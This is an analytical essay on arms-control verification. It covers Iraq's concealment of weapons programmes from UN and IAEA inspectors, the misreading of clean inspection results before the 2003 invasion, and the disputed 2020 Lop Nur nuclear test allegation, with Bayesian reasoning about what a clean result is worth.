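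If that is right, the choice of EMIS was itself part of a designed violation. But Tucker cites no source for the claim about the pictures or the claim about the choice, and other accounts give reasons for the choice that don't involve satellites.

Albright describes an Iraqi evaluation from the second half of 1981, which ranked EMIS first. The published literature covered the method well, and its basic physics was easy to master. Its main equipment was not on export control lists, and Iraqi workshops could make the prototypes. If one machine broke down, the others could keep running. EMIS machines are also large and stationary, which suited inexperienced engineers better than centrifuges did. Albright lists no advantage involving satellites.

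Other sources give further reasons for Iraq's choice of method. Davis and Kay point to Iraq's cheap electricity, much of it from dams that were idle part of the time. Jaffar had worked with accelerators and magnets in Europe. The Los Angeles Times (1991) suggested that Iraq picked the method with the fullest published description instead of contending with export controls on more exotic ones.

The dates also count against Tucker, because pictures that arrived during the war with Iran cannot explain an interest in EMIS that came before it. The physicist Gsponer says he learned in 1979, a year before the war began, that Iraq was interested in EMIS on an industrial scale. That is one man's recollection, but Albright, citing Iraqi documents and a former official, also traces work on the subject to the 1970s.

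Secrecy influenced the choice in another way. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France. In *Revisiting Osirak*, a history based on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed and forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons*, also by Braut-Hegghammer, mentions Saddam's "cardinal rule" against seeking sensitive help from abroad. A method that Iraqis could largely build for themselves fitted that rule. Iraqi scientists told inspectors that they had rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the equipment would attract attention. They were worried that foreign suppliers and governments would find out, which had little to do with satellites.

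Iraq most likely chose EMIS because it could build it quietly, and afterwards disguised the building against satellites. The evidence for the disguise is fairly good. Iraq may also have buried the cable to protect it from bombing, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for leaving a plant worth billions unfenced.

Iraq benefited from the obscurity of EMIS whether or not it chose the method for that reason. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider EMIS a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Analysts missed this route even though they suspected a bomb programme. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), an American intelligence assessment, judged that the loss of Osirak had probably not changed Iraq's long-range nuclear ambitions.

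### False declarations and the truck chase

On 3 April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, and the means of making them. It gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA and the rest to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM).

Iraq started concealment immediately. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008) reproduces a 1998 UNSCOM briefing. The briefing's evidence includes an Iraqi document dated 4 April 1991, which inspectors obtained four years later. It sets out a high-level committee's orders for hiding the purpose of Al Atheer, where Iraq planned to design and make its bomb.

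On 18 April Iraq told the IAEA that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons. Its declarations of other weapons were partly true. According to FAS, Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept back 85. It declared about 38,000 chemical munitions and kept back about 46,000. It declared no biological weapons. Inspectors who check a partly true declaration find real weapons where the state said they would be, which makes it more convincing than a flat denial.

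The first IAEA team reached Tuwaitha in mid-May. Bombs had flattened most of the site, and some buildings looked as though somebody had wrecked them further afterwards and brought in rubble from elsewhere to cover the traces. As soon as the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs that they had buried outside the site. The discs were parts of magnets for enriching uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), and an engineer who fled the country during the visit said he had worked on a huge EMIS project.

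On 23 June inspectors tried to enter a military compound at Abu Ghraib, where the discs had gone. Guards kept them out, but the inspectors photographed crates through the fence and heard heavy machinery moving inside. When Iraq admitted them three days later, the compound was empty.

On 28 June the inspectors arrived without notice, after earlier attempts that had all given Iraq at least six hours' warning. Tucker reports that American satellites had followed the trucks to a transport compound at Fallujah, and that UNSCOM's headquarters in New York passed the location to the team over a secure link. The guards again refused entry but let some inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other members of the team drove some 30 kilometres round the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Many of the magnets were only partly covered.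 Iraqi security men fired shots and searched the photographers, who kept the film. Iraq later assembled a different convoy and let the inspectors examine it. They took two days to confirm that it contained none of the magnets.

This episode suggests that Iraq had not mastered hiding from satellites. Whatever its officials had learned in the 1980s, they could not move 100 truckloads of magnets, some weighing over 50 tons, without being seen from above. Satellite images could also cause false alarms. In July 1991 the United States told UNSCOM that its pictures showed undeclared Scud missiles at a base. Within 48 hours UNSCOM sent a team, which found that the missiles were decoys.

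### Destroying weapons in secret

Iraq later said it had set up a committee under Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's senior ministers, two days after the chase. On 7 July it declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA.

UNSCOM understood that the same committee also decided to destroy many of the weapons Iraq had kept back. The Security Council had required Iraq to destroy its weapons under international supervision, but Iraq destroyed these alone in July 1991 and told nobody until the following March. Inspectors therefore never saw how many weapons there had been or how advanced they were. Iraq said it kept no records. In 1997 it told the Security Council that it had not foreseen a need "to prove the destruction to anybody", though by 2003 it would badly need that proof.

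Iraq also used the destruction to hide equipment it kept. In July 1991 an officer of the Special Republican Guard, Major Izzadin, received Scud engine production equipment that Iraq later claimed to have marked for destruction. He hid it at his villa in Abu Ghraib until March 1992. When UNSCOM learned of the villa from other sources and asked about it, Iraq replied that the equipment had come from Al Alam, a dry riverbed where it had sent about ten truckloads to be blown up.

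UNSCOM found that more than 100 vehicles had been at Al Alam that month, and that destruction began there only after they had left. It suspected a far larger diversion. The villa is good evidence that Iraq used the destruction to hide equipment, but the vehicles are weaker evidence because nobody established what they carried. Iraq denied the whole account.

### Telling the inspectors what they already knew

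Iraq usually admitted an activity after inspectors had proof of it, and it presented each new declaration as complete. The photographs of 28 June led to the declaration of 7 July. In September 1991 inspectors raided two buildings in Baghdad at dawn and found the records of the weapons programme. The buildings were across the street from hotels where other inspectors had stayed for months. Iraqi forces held the team in a parking lot for four days before letting it leave with the documents. In October Iraq admitted that it had done research on nuclear weapons, and a week later that it had built Al Atheer for that purpose.

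Tucker says Iraqi officials tried to work out how much the inspectors knew and wrote their declarations to match. Over time, the declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. FAS reports that UNSCOM was still complaining about this in 1998.

Fitting declarations to what inspectors already know defeats a natural test of honesty, which is to compare a state's declarations with the inspectors' own findings and trust the state more if the two agree. Suppose Iraq has 100 secret buildings, and the inspectors know about 40 and ask about all of them. If Iraq declares only those 40, every comparison matches while 60 buildings remain hidden.

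The inspectors responded by withholding some of what they knew. If they had asked about only 20 of the 40 buildings they knew of, an honest declaration would still have included the other 20, while one fitted to their questions would probably have left most of them out. The inspectors could use the 20 withheld buildings to test a declaration until they revealed them, and would then need other buildings they had not revealed.

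### Surprise visits that found nothing

The early surprise inspections worked well, mainly on the nuclear and missile programmes. Tucker writes that after 1992, UNSCOM and the IAEA repeatedly raided sites where intelligence agencies suspected hidden weapons, but the inspectors found nothing. Some sites looked as if somebody had carefully cleaned them.

Iraqi intelligence spied on the inspectors by bugging their hotel rooms, meeting rooms and offices, tapping their telephones, listening to their radio communications and placing agents inside UNSCOM's Baghdad office. Tucker repeats a story from *Der Spiegel* about Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and head of armaments, who fled to Jordan in 1995. When UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, met him there, Kamel reportedly recognised Ekeus's interpreter as a spy he had planted himself, and refused to talk in front of him.

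Iraq could sometimes learn of an inspection without using spies. Inspectors needed a helicopter to reach distant sites, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice so that its air defences would not shoot. Inspectors named a large block of airspace to hide their destination, but an official who knew of a secret site inside that block could guess where they were going. Iraq also gained time to remove evidence by delaying inspectors at the gate. In March 1996 it kept a team out of a ministry building for 18 hours. Asked about a burning incinerator inside, Iraq's UN ambassador answered, "Every building has some kind of smoke coming out." UNSCOM's deputy chairman conceded that any incriminating papers had probably gone by the time the team got in.

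A surprise inspection works only if the evader does not learn the inspectors' choice in advance, as with the lottery between books first and search first. Tucker thinks the UN was slow to accept this because its staff were used to sharing information openly. UNSCOM eventually set up secure rooms, restricted its reports and had inspectors use call signs instead of names on the radio.

Spying was only one possible reason for the empty sites, and Tucker does not say it explains them all. If Iraq had destroyed most of its hidden weapons in 1991, a team looking for Scuds in 1993 would have found nothing even if nobody had warned the Iraqis. But Iraq was still hiding documents and components at that time, so inspectors could still have found something. The empty sites alone therefore do not show how often Iraq had received a warning.

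### Looking where Iraq could not tidy up

Inspectors came to rely more on evidence that Iraq did not control. Satellite pictures were too secret for UNSCOM to keep, so from September 1991 it used an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, and kept the film. It also set up an analysis unit in New York that by 1996 chose most of the targets for surprise visits.

Interviewers questioned Iraqi scientists repeatedly over several years and pressed them on contradictions. Sometimes a gap in the answers was enough to reveal concealment. Iraq said only ten scientists had worked on its biological programme, which it described as defensive research. UNSCOM noticed the list had senior officials and technicians but no middle managers, and eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part.

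Iraq said its desert factory at Al Hakam made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. The factory's dryer produced particles too small to settle on crops but the right size to reach deep into people's lungs. Yet many inspectors thought nobody could have made biological weapons there, because the building lacked the safety equipment that a Western laboratory would need. Iraq later admitted making thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam. Tucker cites this as a case of Western analysts assuming that other countries work as theirs do, and says Iraqi officials set out to exploit that habit. But Iraq may just as well have left out the equipment because it was indifferent to the workers' safety.

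### Seventeen tons of growth medium

The best detective work concerned growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts of it to test patient samples, while a weapons factory uses it in bulk.

UNSCOM asked Western companies what they had sold and learned that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium in 1988 alone. UNSCOM could account for 22 tons, which left about 17 missing. Iraq said it had bought the missing medium for hospitals and sent it to four regional clinics, and that rioters had burned down all four after the Gulf War.

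UNSCOM compared this story with facts that Iraq could not change:

- Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year between 1987 and 1994. At that rate, 17 tons would have lasted at least 85 years.
- The types of medium that Iraq had bought in bulk did not include those that hospitals use most for diagnosis, though they were suitable for growing anthrax.
- Medium spoils quickly once somebody opens the package, so hospitals normally buy it in packs of 0.1 to 1 kilogram. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

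Together these facts left little reason to believe the hospital story, though they did not show where the 17 tons went and were not direct proof of a weapon. Tucker thinks earlier successes had made Iraqi officials careless about their cover stories. The story was probably also weak because the sales records were abroad. Iraq could clean out a building before inspectors arrived, but it could not change a supplier's invoices, and it may not have known which suppliers had talked.

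In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme. FAS attributes the admission to pressure from UNSCOM's evidence. UNSCOM's 1998 briefing also describes an implicit bargain, in which Aziz would provide facts about the programme if UNSCOM's June report was favourable enough on missiles and chemical weapons. The two explanations can both be true, since Iraq would have had more reason to trade a secret that UNSCOM had already half uncovered. Iraq still claimed that it had never weaponised the agents and had destroyed them all before the war.

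### Hussein Kamel's defection

That June, UNSCOM was ready to consider moving its missile and chemical investigations to routine monitoring. On 8 August, Kamel left for Jordan. Twelve days later, an Iraqi general invited Ekeus to a farm that the general said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, UNSCOM's team found boxes containing well over half a million pages of documents, along with photographs, computer disks and weapon components.

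The revelations that followed went far beyond what inspectors had worked out. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had begun a crash programme to build a bomb within six months from the enriched fuel in its research reactors. That fuel was under IAEA inspection, so Iraq had gone back to route A. Albright writes that the programme was several months behind schedule when bombing stopped it. Iraq had also continued some missile work after 1992. In one project, it used staff and buildings that UNSCOM was monitoring to try to copy the gyroscopes that guide Scuds.

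Iraq's crash programme to build a nuclear weapon and its missile gyroscopes came to light largely because Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fell out with the regime and defected in August 1995. A record of the inspectors' work drawn up that June would not have counted either as a miss.

Iraq may have selected even these documents to fit what the inspectors were about to learn. It blamed all the concealment on Kamel and said he had hidden the papers on his own. But UNSCOM's aerial pictures showed nothing stored at the farm before he left and a burst of deliveries the day after. Defectors said that officials had gathered the papers from several places and sorted them into those to hand over and those to keep. UNSCOM found that important categories were missing, including production records and suppliers' names.

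### How much one case can prove

Most of this account comes from the inspectors' side. Tucker, Davis, Kay, Thorne and Albright all took part in the inspections. UNSCOM gave its 1998 briefing to justify continuing its search, and inspectors who keep finding empty buildings have some reason to credit their opponent with great skill. Defectors may exaggerate to seem more valuable.

Documents and Iraqi admissions also support the core of this account. Inspectors seized the enrichment plants' monthly progress reports, and the order about Al Atheer is an Iraqi document. Iraq admitted hiding weapons in 1991, hiding documents until 1993, and concealing its success in making missiles until August 1995. There was much less evidence for UNSCOM's belief that a central organisation was still hiding weapons in 1998.

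Iraq's actions did not all follow a single plan. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a leadership that could not decide how much to reveal, because neither confession nor denial seemed likely to end sanctions, and that had persistent trouble controlling its own officials. Some officials also deceived their superiors. In 1989 the EMIS programme enriched a few grams of uranium to more than 20 per cent, using a procedure that could never have produced a useful amount. Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official, told Albright that this was a trick to quiet critics of Jaffar's late and expensive project.

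Iraq's government studied its inspectors, learned some of their plans and changed its methods in response. This case can't be used to calculate a success rate. Iraq's concealment became known because the country lost a war and a senior insider defected. States that hid their weapons successfully are missing from the literature, as are states that considered cheating but decided that inspection made it too risky.

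Even within Iraq, some programmes were easier to hide than others. Ordinary inspections missed the EMIS programme for years, but it came to light within two months of the first postwar visit. The biological programme stayed hidden for more than four years under the same intrusive inspections, probably because a fermenter has innocent uses and is much easier to explain than a warehouse of large magnets. Money also helped, because Iraq could afford duplicate plants, a worldwide purchasing network and a cover story for each. Tucker doubted that many other developing countries could pay for deception on that scale.

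## Clean results read as concealment: Iraq in 2003 and Lop Nur in 2020

Iraq's deceptions through the 1990s gave observers good reason to distrust inspections that found nothing. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no banned stockpiles, American officials could reply that a government so practised at hiding weapons would naturally look clean, but Iraq turned out to have no such stockpiles.

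The same reply can be used against any state. Once a rival expects violations designed around the verifier, it is less reassured by a clean result, in which the verifier finds no violation. A state that has kept the agreement may then be unable to clear itself.

### How far a clean result should lower suspicion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much less. Let *p* be the probability that an observer gave to a violation before the inspection, and *d* the chance that the verifier would catch that violation if it existed. If the verifier never raises false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

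*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

For an observer who starts at 50 per cent, this gives:

| Chance of detecting the hidden violation | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 5% | 49% |

The right *d* is the detection rate for the violation the observer suspects. In the inspectorate example, an observer who feared a secret plant but used the 93.1 per cent average would lower the probability of one to about 6.5 per cent after a clean result, when the correct answer was 38 per cent.

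Even when inspectors have only a 5 per cent chance of detecting a violation, a clean result lowers suspicion slightly. It can raise suspicion only if a guilty state is more likely than an innocent one to produce it. This does happen, as when inspectors find a freshly scrubbed hall where an ordinary factory would be dirty. The scrubbing is then the evidence, and its weight depends on how often innocent factories are scrubbed. Without such evidence, it is a mistake to treat a clean result as a sign of guilt, although the result can be nearly worthless.

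Repeated inspections help if their chances of success are independent. Three clean results in a row, each from an inspection with a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, would then lower the observer's estimate that there is a violation from 50 to 18 per cent. If the same blind spot would cause all three inspections to miss it, the estimate should stay at 38 per cent, its level after the first clean result.

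Ignoring clean results also weakens the reason to comply. The state in the earlier example gains 1 from an undetected secret plant and loses 4 if caught, with a 40 per cent chance of detection. Complying is therefore worth 0 and building the plant is worth −1. If a rival disregards half of all clean results and imposes the same loss of 4 anyway, complying is worth −2 and building −2.5, so the advantage of complying has halved. If the rival disregards every clean result, the advantage is zero and the state does no worse by building the plant.

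### What the inspectors found in Iraq

In November 2002, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to readmit inspectors, four years after the last ones had left. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA again handled nuclear inspections. The inspectors had about four months before the invasion.

In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, Robert Kelley, who was deputy for analysis on the IAEA's team, recounts how the team checked several American claims. One was based on a CIA analyst's view that high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges. The inspectors went through the purchase records, manufacturing, tests and stockpiles of an Iraqi rocket programme and concluded that the tubes were for copies of an Italian rocket, the Medusa. Iraq already had thousands of identical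 tubes. The CIA had asked only one military intelligence centre whether the tubes could be for a rocket. The centre replied that ground-launched rockets did not need such good tubes, apparently unaware that Iraq was copying an air-launched one.

Another claim was that Iraq had sought uranium ore from Niger. The IAEA waited several months for the documents behind this claim. Once they arrived, the team leader took only hours to show that they were crude forgeries. President Bush also showed satellite pictures of renewed activity at Al Furat, a former centrifuge site. Inspectors had access to the building and knew it was used to repair anti-aircraft missiles.

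Kelley writes that by early 2003 his team knew with very high confidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapons effort of any kind. The inspectors had established that the tubes were for rockets, which was stronger evidence than finding an empty building. Anyone who suspected concealment would have had to explain away a whole rocket programme, with its records and stockpiles.

In the 1990s, UNSCOM established that Iraq had imported large amounts of weapons material before 1991, and Iraq could not document what had become of it. UNMOVIC found no stockpile, but it could not account for the material either.

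### Why governments discounted the findings

Kelley mainly blames politics. A contact at the US mission in Vienna advised him to give up because "they don't want to hear what you have to say". He is defending his own team's work, so his account of Washington's motives deserves some caution, but the points about the forgeries and the rockets do not depend on it.

Some of the claims also came with an explanation for why inspectors would find nothing. A defector known as Curveball said Iraq had put biological weapons plants in trucks and kept them moving, so finding an empty building did not contradict his story. Bush said the scientists inspectors interviewed were really intelligence officers with coached answers, so anybody who believed him could disregard all the interviews.

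David Kay, one of the inspectors of 1991, argued for the invasion and afterwards led the Iraq Survey Group, the CIA's search for the weapons. In *Searching for the Truth About Iraq's WMD*, an interview with the Arms Control Association, he says that inspectors had caught Iraqi officials in so many lies after 1991 that nobody believed them when they later told the truth. Iraq was known for keeping records of almost everything, so its claim to have no records of destroying its weapons sounded like another lie, though in some cases it was true.

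### What the Iraq Survey Group established

"We were almost all wrong," Kay told the US Senate in January 2004. His group had found no stockpiles. It confirmed that the tubes were for rockets, and Kay expected its final report to show that most of the missing material had not gone into new weapons. Iraq had used much of it in the war with Iran. Some had disappeared in the chaos of two lost wars, and Iraqis had destroyed some in ways they were embarrassed to admit. One disposal of biological agents may have endangered people in Baghdad, and those responsible did not tell the UN, partly because they feared what Saddam would do if he found out.

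Between 2004 and 2011, American forces did recover almost 5,000 chemical munitions left over from the 1980s. Kay had roughly predicted this when he said that a few old rockets and mortars might turn up.

The group also found plenty of deception. Scientists admitted that they had not told UNMOVIC the truth in interviews and that officials had briefed them beforehand. They led Kay's team to documents and equipment they had hidden. Iraqi officials had discussed which facilities to leave out of their declaration to the UN, and had put equipment where inspectors were reluctant to search, including in a mosque. Foreign engineers had secretly helped Iraq with missiles.

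So Bush was partly right about the coaching, but an observer who detected all these tricks would still have been wrong about the stockpiles. Kelley remembers the Iraqis as highly cooperative, which seems to contradict Kay, but Kelley worked on nuclear matters and most of Kay's examples concern biology, chemistry and missiles.

### Why a disarmed state obstructed inspectors

If Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles, its behaviour in the 1990s needs another explanation, usually *deterrence by doubt*. On this view, Saddam gave up the weapons but kept anyone from being certain of it, because he wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to think he might still have them. He told an FBI interviewer in June 2004 that he had worried about Iran discovering how weak Iraq was.

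A rival explanation is *regime security*. The organisations that had hidden weapons and documents also protected Saddam from assassins and coups. From the mid-1990s, UNSCOM tried to uncover the concealment system, so it asked to enter those organisations' offices and question their officers. To Saddam, a foreign team mapping his bodyguard was dangerous even if the guards were hiding nothing illegal. His fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM to collect intelligence. Kay likewise found that Iraq had intended much of its hiding in the 1990s to protect buildings from American bombing.

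A government that wants others to believe it has weapons should leave hints of them, while one protecting its leader should resist inspectors mainly at palaces and security headquarters. Iraq loudly insisted that it had no weapons, which a bluffing government would be unlikely to do, so regime security seems to explain its behaviour in the late 1990s better than bluffing does. Regime security does not explain why scientists hid their own careless disposal, and Saddam may have welcomed some doubt in Tehran even if he did not obstruct inspectors to create it.

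Under either explanation, Iraq would have obstructed inspectors even if it had no stockpiles, so obstruction was much weaker evidence of weapons than it appeared at the time.

### How the findings should have counted

Suppose a government was 80 per cent sure in 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and thought that inspectors with free access would catch such a programme 90 per cent of the time. A clean inspection should have lowered its confidence to 29 per cent. If the government was also 80 per cent sure that Iraq had a small hidden stock of anthrax, which the same inspectors might have had a 5 per cent chance of finding, the clean inspection should have lowered that confidence only to 79 per cent.

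Kay makes the same distinction in hindsight. He thinks the monitoring system in place before 1998 would easily have detected a restarted nuclear programme but could not have stopped small-scale cheating, which can be serious in biology. Governments that grouped all these weapons as "weapons of mass destruction" could extend their justified doubts about anthrax to the nuclear question, where the inspectors had good answers.

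Distrust of clean results is sometimes justified. In the same interview, Kay points out that the IAEA missed a secret programme in Iran for about 18 years and another in Libya for perhaps 12 to 15. But the inspectors in Iraq in 2003 had far broader rights of access than routine IAEA inspections allow, and they knew the country's old nuclear programme in detail. The IAEA's failures elsewhere were therefore a poor guide to how likely it was to miss one in Iraq.

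According to Kelley, the misjudgement led to hundreds of thousands of deaths and years of instability in the region, and the search that followed cost a billion dollars.

### The accusation against China

Outsiders have had to judge Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in the western desert, from a distance. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. In *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Liang (2026) calls this Washington's first direct accusation that China had broken its obligations under the test-ban treaty, which both countries have signed but neither has ratified.

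China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was fabricating a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the alleged test as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude as 2.75. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan, some 450 miles away, had recorded the event. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". In Geneva later that month he called it "a probable explosion", according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

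The June 2020 event was tiny. Ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to a column published by the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Even the smallest of them produced waves about 140 times as large as those of the 2020 event, so recognising the old tests is weak evidence that anyone could recognise this one.

### A clean result that was hardly a result

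On 6 February, Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, the treaty organisation that runs the IMS, said that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day in question, and that closer analysis had not changed this. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) said that the network had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far below that level, so the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

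*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) finds it unclear why the two statements differ. They do not strictly contradict each other, since a network can record a tremor without finding evidence that a bomb caused it. But the first sounded as though it cleared China. If the IMS had a 5 per cent chance of identifying a test that looked this small, an observer who thought a test 50 per cent likely before that statement should still have thought it 49 per cent likely afterwards.

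The CTBTO said it could not tell, and taking it seriously means accepting that answer. Quoting its first statement as proof of China's innocence is the opposite of Washington's mistake over Iraq, which was to read clean results as concealment.

### What outside specialists could make of it

NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, found the same signal and estimated that an explosion producing it would have been equivalent to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their path, were strong relative to its shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Explosions often produce that pattern, but small earthquakes can too, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR knew of only one such station for this signal. The institute could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

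In February 2022 a larger event, of magnitude 4.8, occurred close to the test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared recordings from across central Asia and found that the event resembled past earthquakes in the region more than past nuclear tests. The same comparison is much less reliable with one weak recording.

When the United States published its recording of the 2020 event, Gibbons noticed another signal from a similar direction about ten seconds before the one labelled as the explosion. *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, published by Lawyers, Guns & Money, reproduces his comment.

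The firmest outside interpretation comes from *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests*, which the German research institute SWP published in August 2026. The paper describes the evidence as inconclusive but argues that the double signal fits neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast. It suggests that a bomb went off in a cavity, which then collapsed and caused the second signal.

The collapse explanation has two problems. The explosion would have to come first, but the signal that Washington labelled as the explosion appears to be the later one. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are also about 60 kilometres apart, much too far for a cavity and its own collapse. The coordinates may be badly off, since NORSAR says the location cannot be determined precisely from the data. If so, they do not rule out a collapse, but they also do not place the event under the test site, which Osugi puts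 more than 100 kilometres from the published coordinates.

SWP's argument from the size of the explosion is weaker still. SWP takes an American estimate of 10 tonnes, multiplies it by a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock, and gets 200 to 400 tonnes. It then says a yield that large strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments are less powerful. But the large yield follows only if somebody fired a bomb in a cavity, which is what the argument is supposed to establish. The calculation does show how large an explosion in a cavity could be and still produce a tremor of this size. With NORSAR's range, the same factors give 60 to 600 tonnes.

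### Pictures from above and small events nearby

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite pictures of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change and called the result inconclusive. The pictures would look the same if China had used another part of the site or prepared a tunnel before March. They add that if China did hold the test, it must have gone to great lengths to hide the visible and seismic signs.

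They also searched geological databases for an event at Lop Nur that day and found none. The only candidate was a magnitude 4.1 tremor about 200 kilometres away, more than an hour after the alleged test. The search missed the event that the CTBTO later described, so the databases were evidently not sensitive enough to rule out such an event.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched more thoroughly, using correlators with 76 past events as patterns. He did not know the time of the alleged test, so he covered three days and an area roughly the size of France. The routine catalogue listed one event there on 22 June. The correlators produced 12 for that day and 30 for all three days, mostly at spots with known seismic or industrial activity. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests mining.

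These are automatic detections that no analyst has yet reviewed, and Kitov does not identify any of them as the alleged test. A correlator might also miss an explosion at a spot where no earlier event supplied a pattern. Still, his list shows that small events are common. At ten a day, the area would have about 3,650 a year. If only one in 100 looked like an explosion at a single station, there would be about 36 suspicious events a year without any nuclear test. Mining blasts are also explosions, so proof that the 2020 event was an explosion would not prove that it was nuclear.

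### The case for taking the charge seriously

The United States may have intelligence it has not published, but Yeaw would not tell NPR whether it does. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies China's nuclear programme, takes the claims seriously partly because they might rest on secret analysis and partly because there has been so much activity at Lop Nur. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a March report in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence agencies believe China has carried out a series of very small tests in recent years. China also has a motive to test, because it is enlarging its arsenal and has conducted 45 known tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States.

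TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out that the State Department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention such testing in China. The Lop Nur event was then almost five years old. Better methods of analysis could explain why the accusation came later, and Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments with chemical explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped. Politics could also explain the timing, since the accusation came shortly after Trump's announcement about testing.

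Some of the suspicion rests on China's secrecy. Earlier State Department assessments cited its "lack of transparency" about testing as a reason for concern, according to Kurdistan24's *U.S. Alleges China Conducted Secret Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Pact Expires*, and SWP counts it against Beijing that it has not offered a convincing alternative explanation. Secrecy is some evidence of a violation, because a state with nothing to hide can open up more easily. But a site that does legal work on warheads also has secrets, as Saddam's bodyguard did, and if the event was a small earthquake, China may have no explanation to give.

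### What could separate a hidden test from no test

A recording from a second, closer station could narrow down the location and perhaps the depth. A source 10 kilometres down would clear China, because nobody buries a bomb that deep, whereas a shallow one directly under a tunnel would count heavily against it. SWP says that national monitoring stations also recorded the event, and their owners could publish the data. China could also release recordings from its own seismometers. Outsiders would suspect tampering, but they could check whether the recordings fit the one from Kazakhstan.

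Radioactive gas could show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves cannot do. Osugi notes that nobody has announced a detection. It is too late to collect new samples, because xenon-133, one of the main gases that monitors look for, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. Measurements from the summer of 2020 may still be worth re-examining, but a clean result would lower suspicion only a little, because gas from a well-sealed test may never reach a sensor.

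Inspectors on the ground could look for the cavity and for longer-lived radioactive material, both of which would still be there. The test-ban treaty provides for such inspections once it is in force, but nine of the 44 countries that must first ratify it have not done so, including the United States and China. The location is also uncertain, and a single inspection could not cover both of the CTBTO's locations because the treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction. The treaty also encourages states to give notice of chemical explosions above 300 tonnes. Osugi thinks this might prevent suspicions like these, but a 15-tonne blast would be far below that threshold.

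Inspectors would also need to know what counts as a violation. The United States holds that the treaty bans any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but Rodgers and Bermudez point out that the treaty does not define a nuclear test. An explosion in a tunnel could be a permitted experiment that stops short of a chain reaction, or a safety test that released more energy than its designers expected, as an American one did in 1957 when it produced 500 tonnes.

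The United States could release more of its intelligence. SWP accepts that protecting sources is a legitimate reason not to, but secrecy can also keep errors from being found. The Niger documents supported a false accusation for months while the IAEA had no chance to examine them. Washington could show its evidence privately to a few seismologists from countries with no stake in the dispute, which would protect most of the secrets and still expose an obvious error.

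The two governments have begun to talk. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a September *Wall Street Journal* report of quiet talks about China's arsenal and the doubts over its compliance. In October, Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. Rodgers and Bermudez had also proposed such visits for the test sites.

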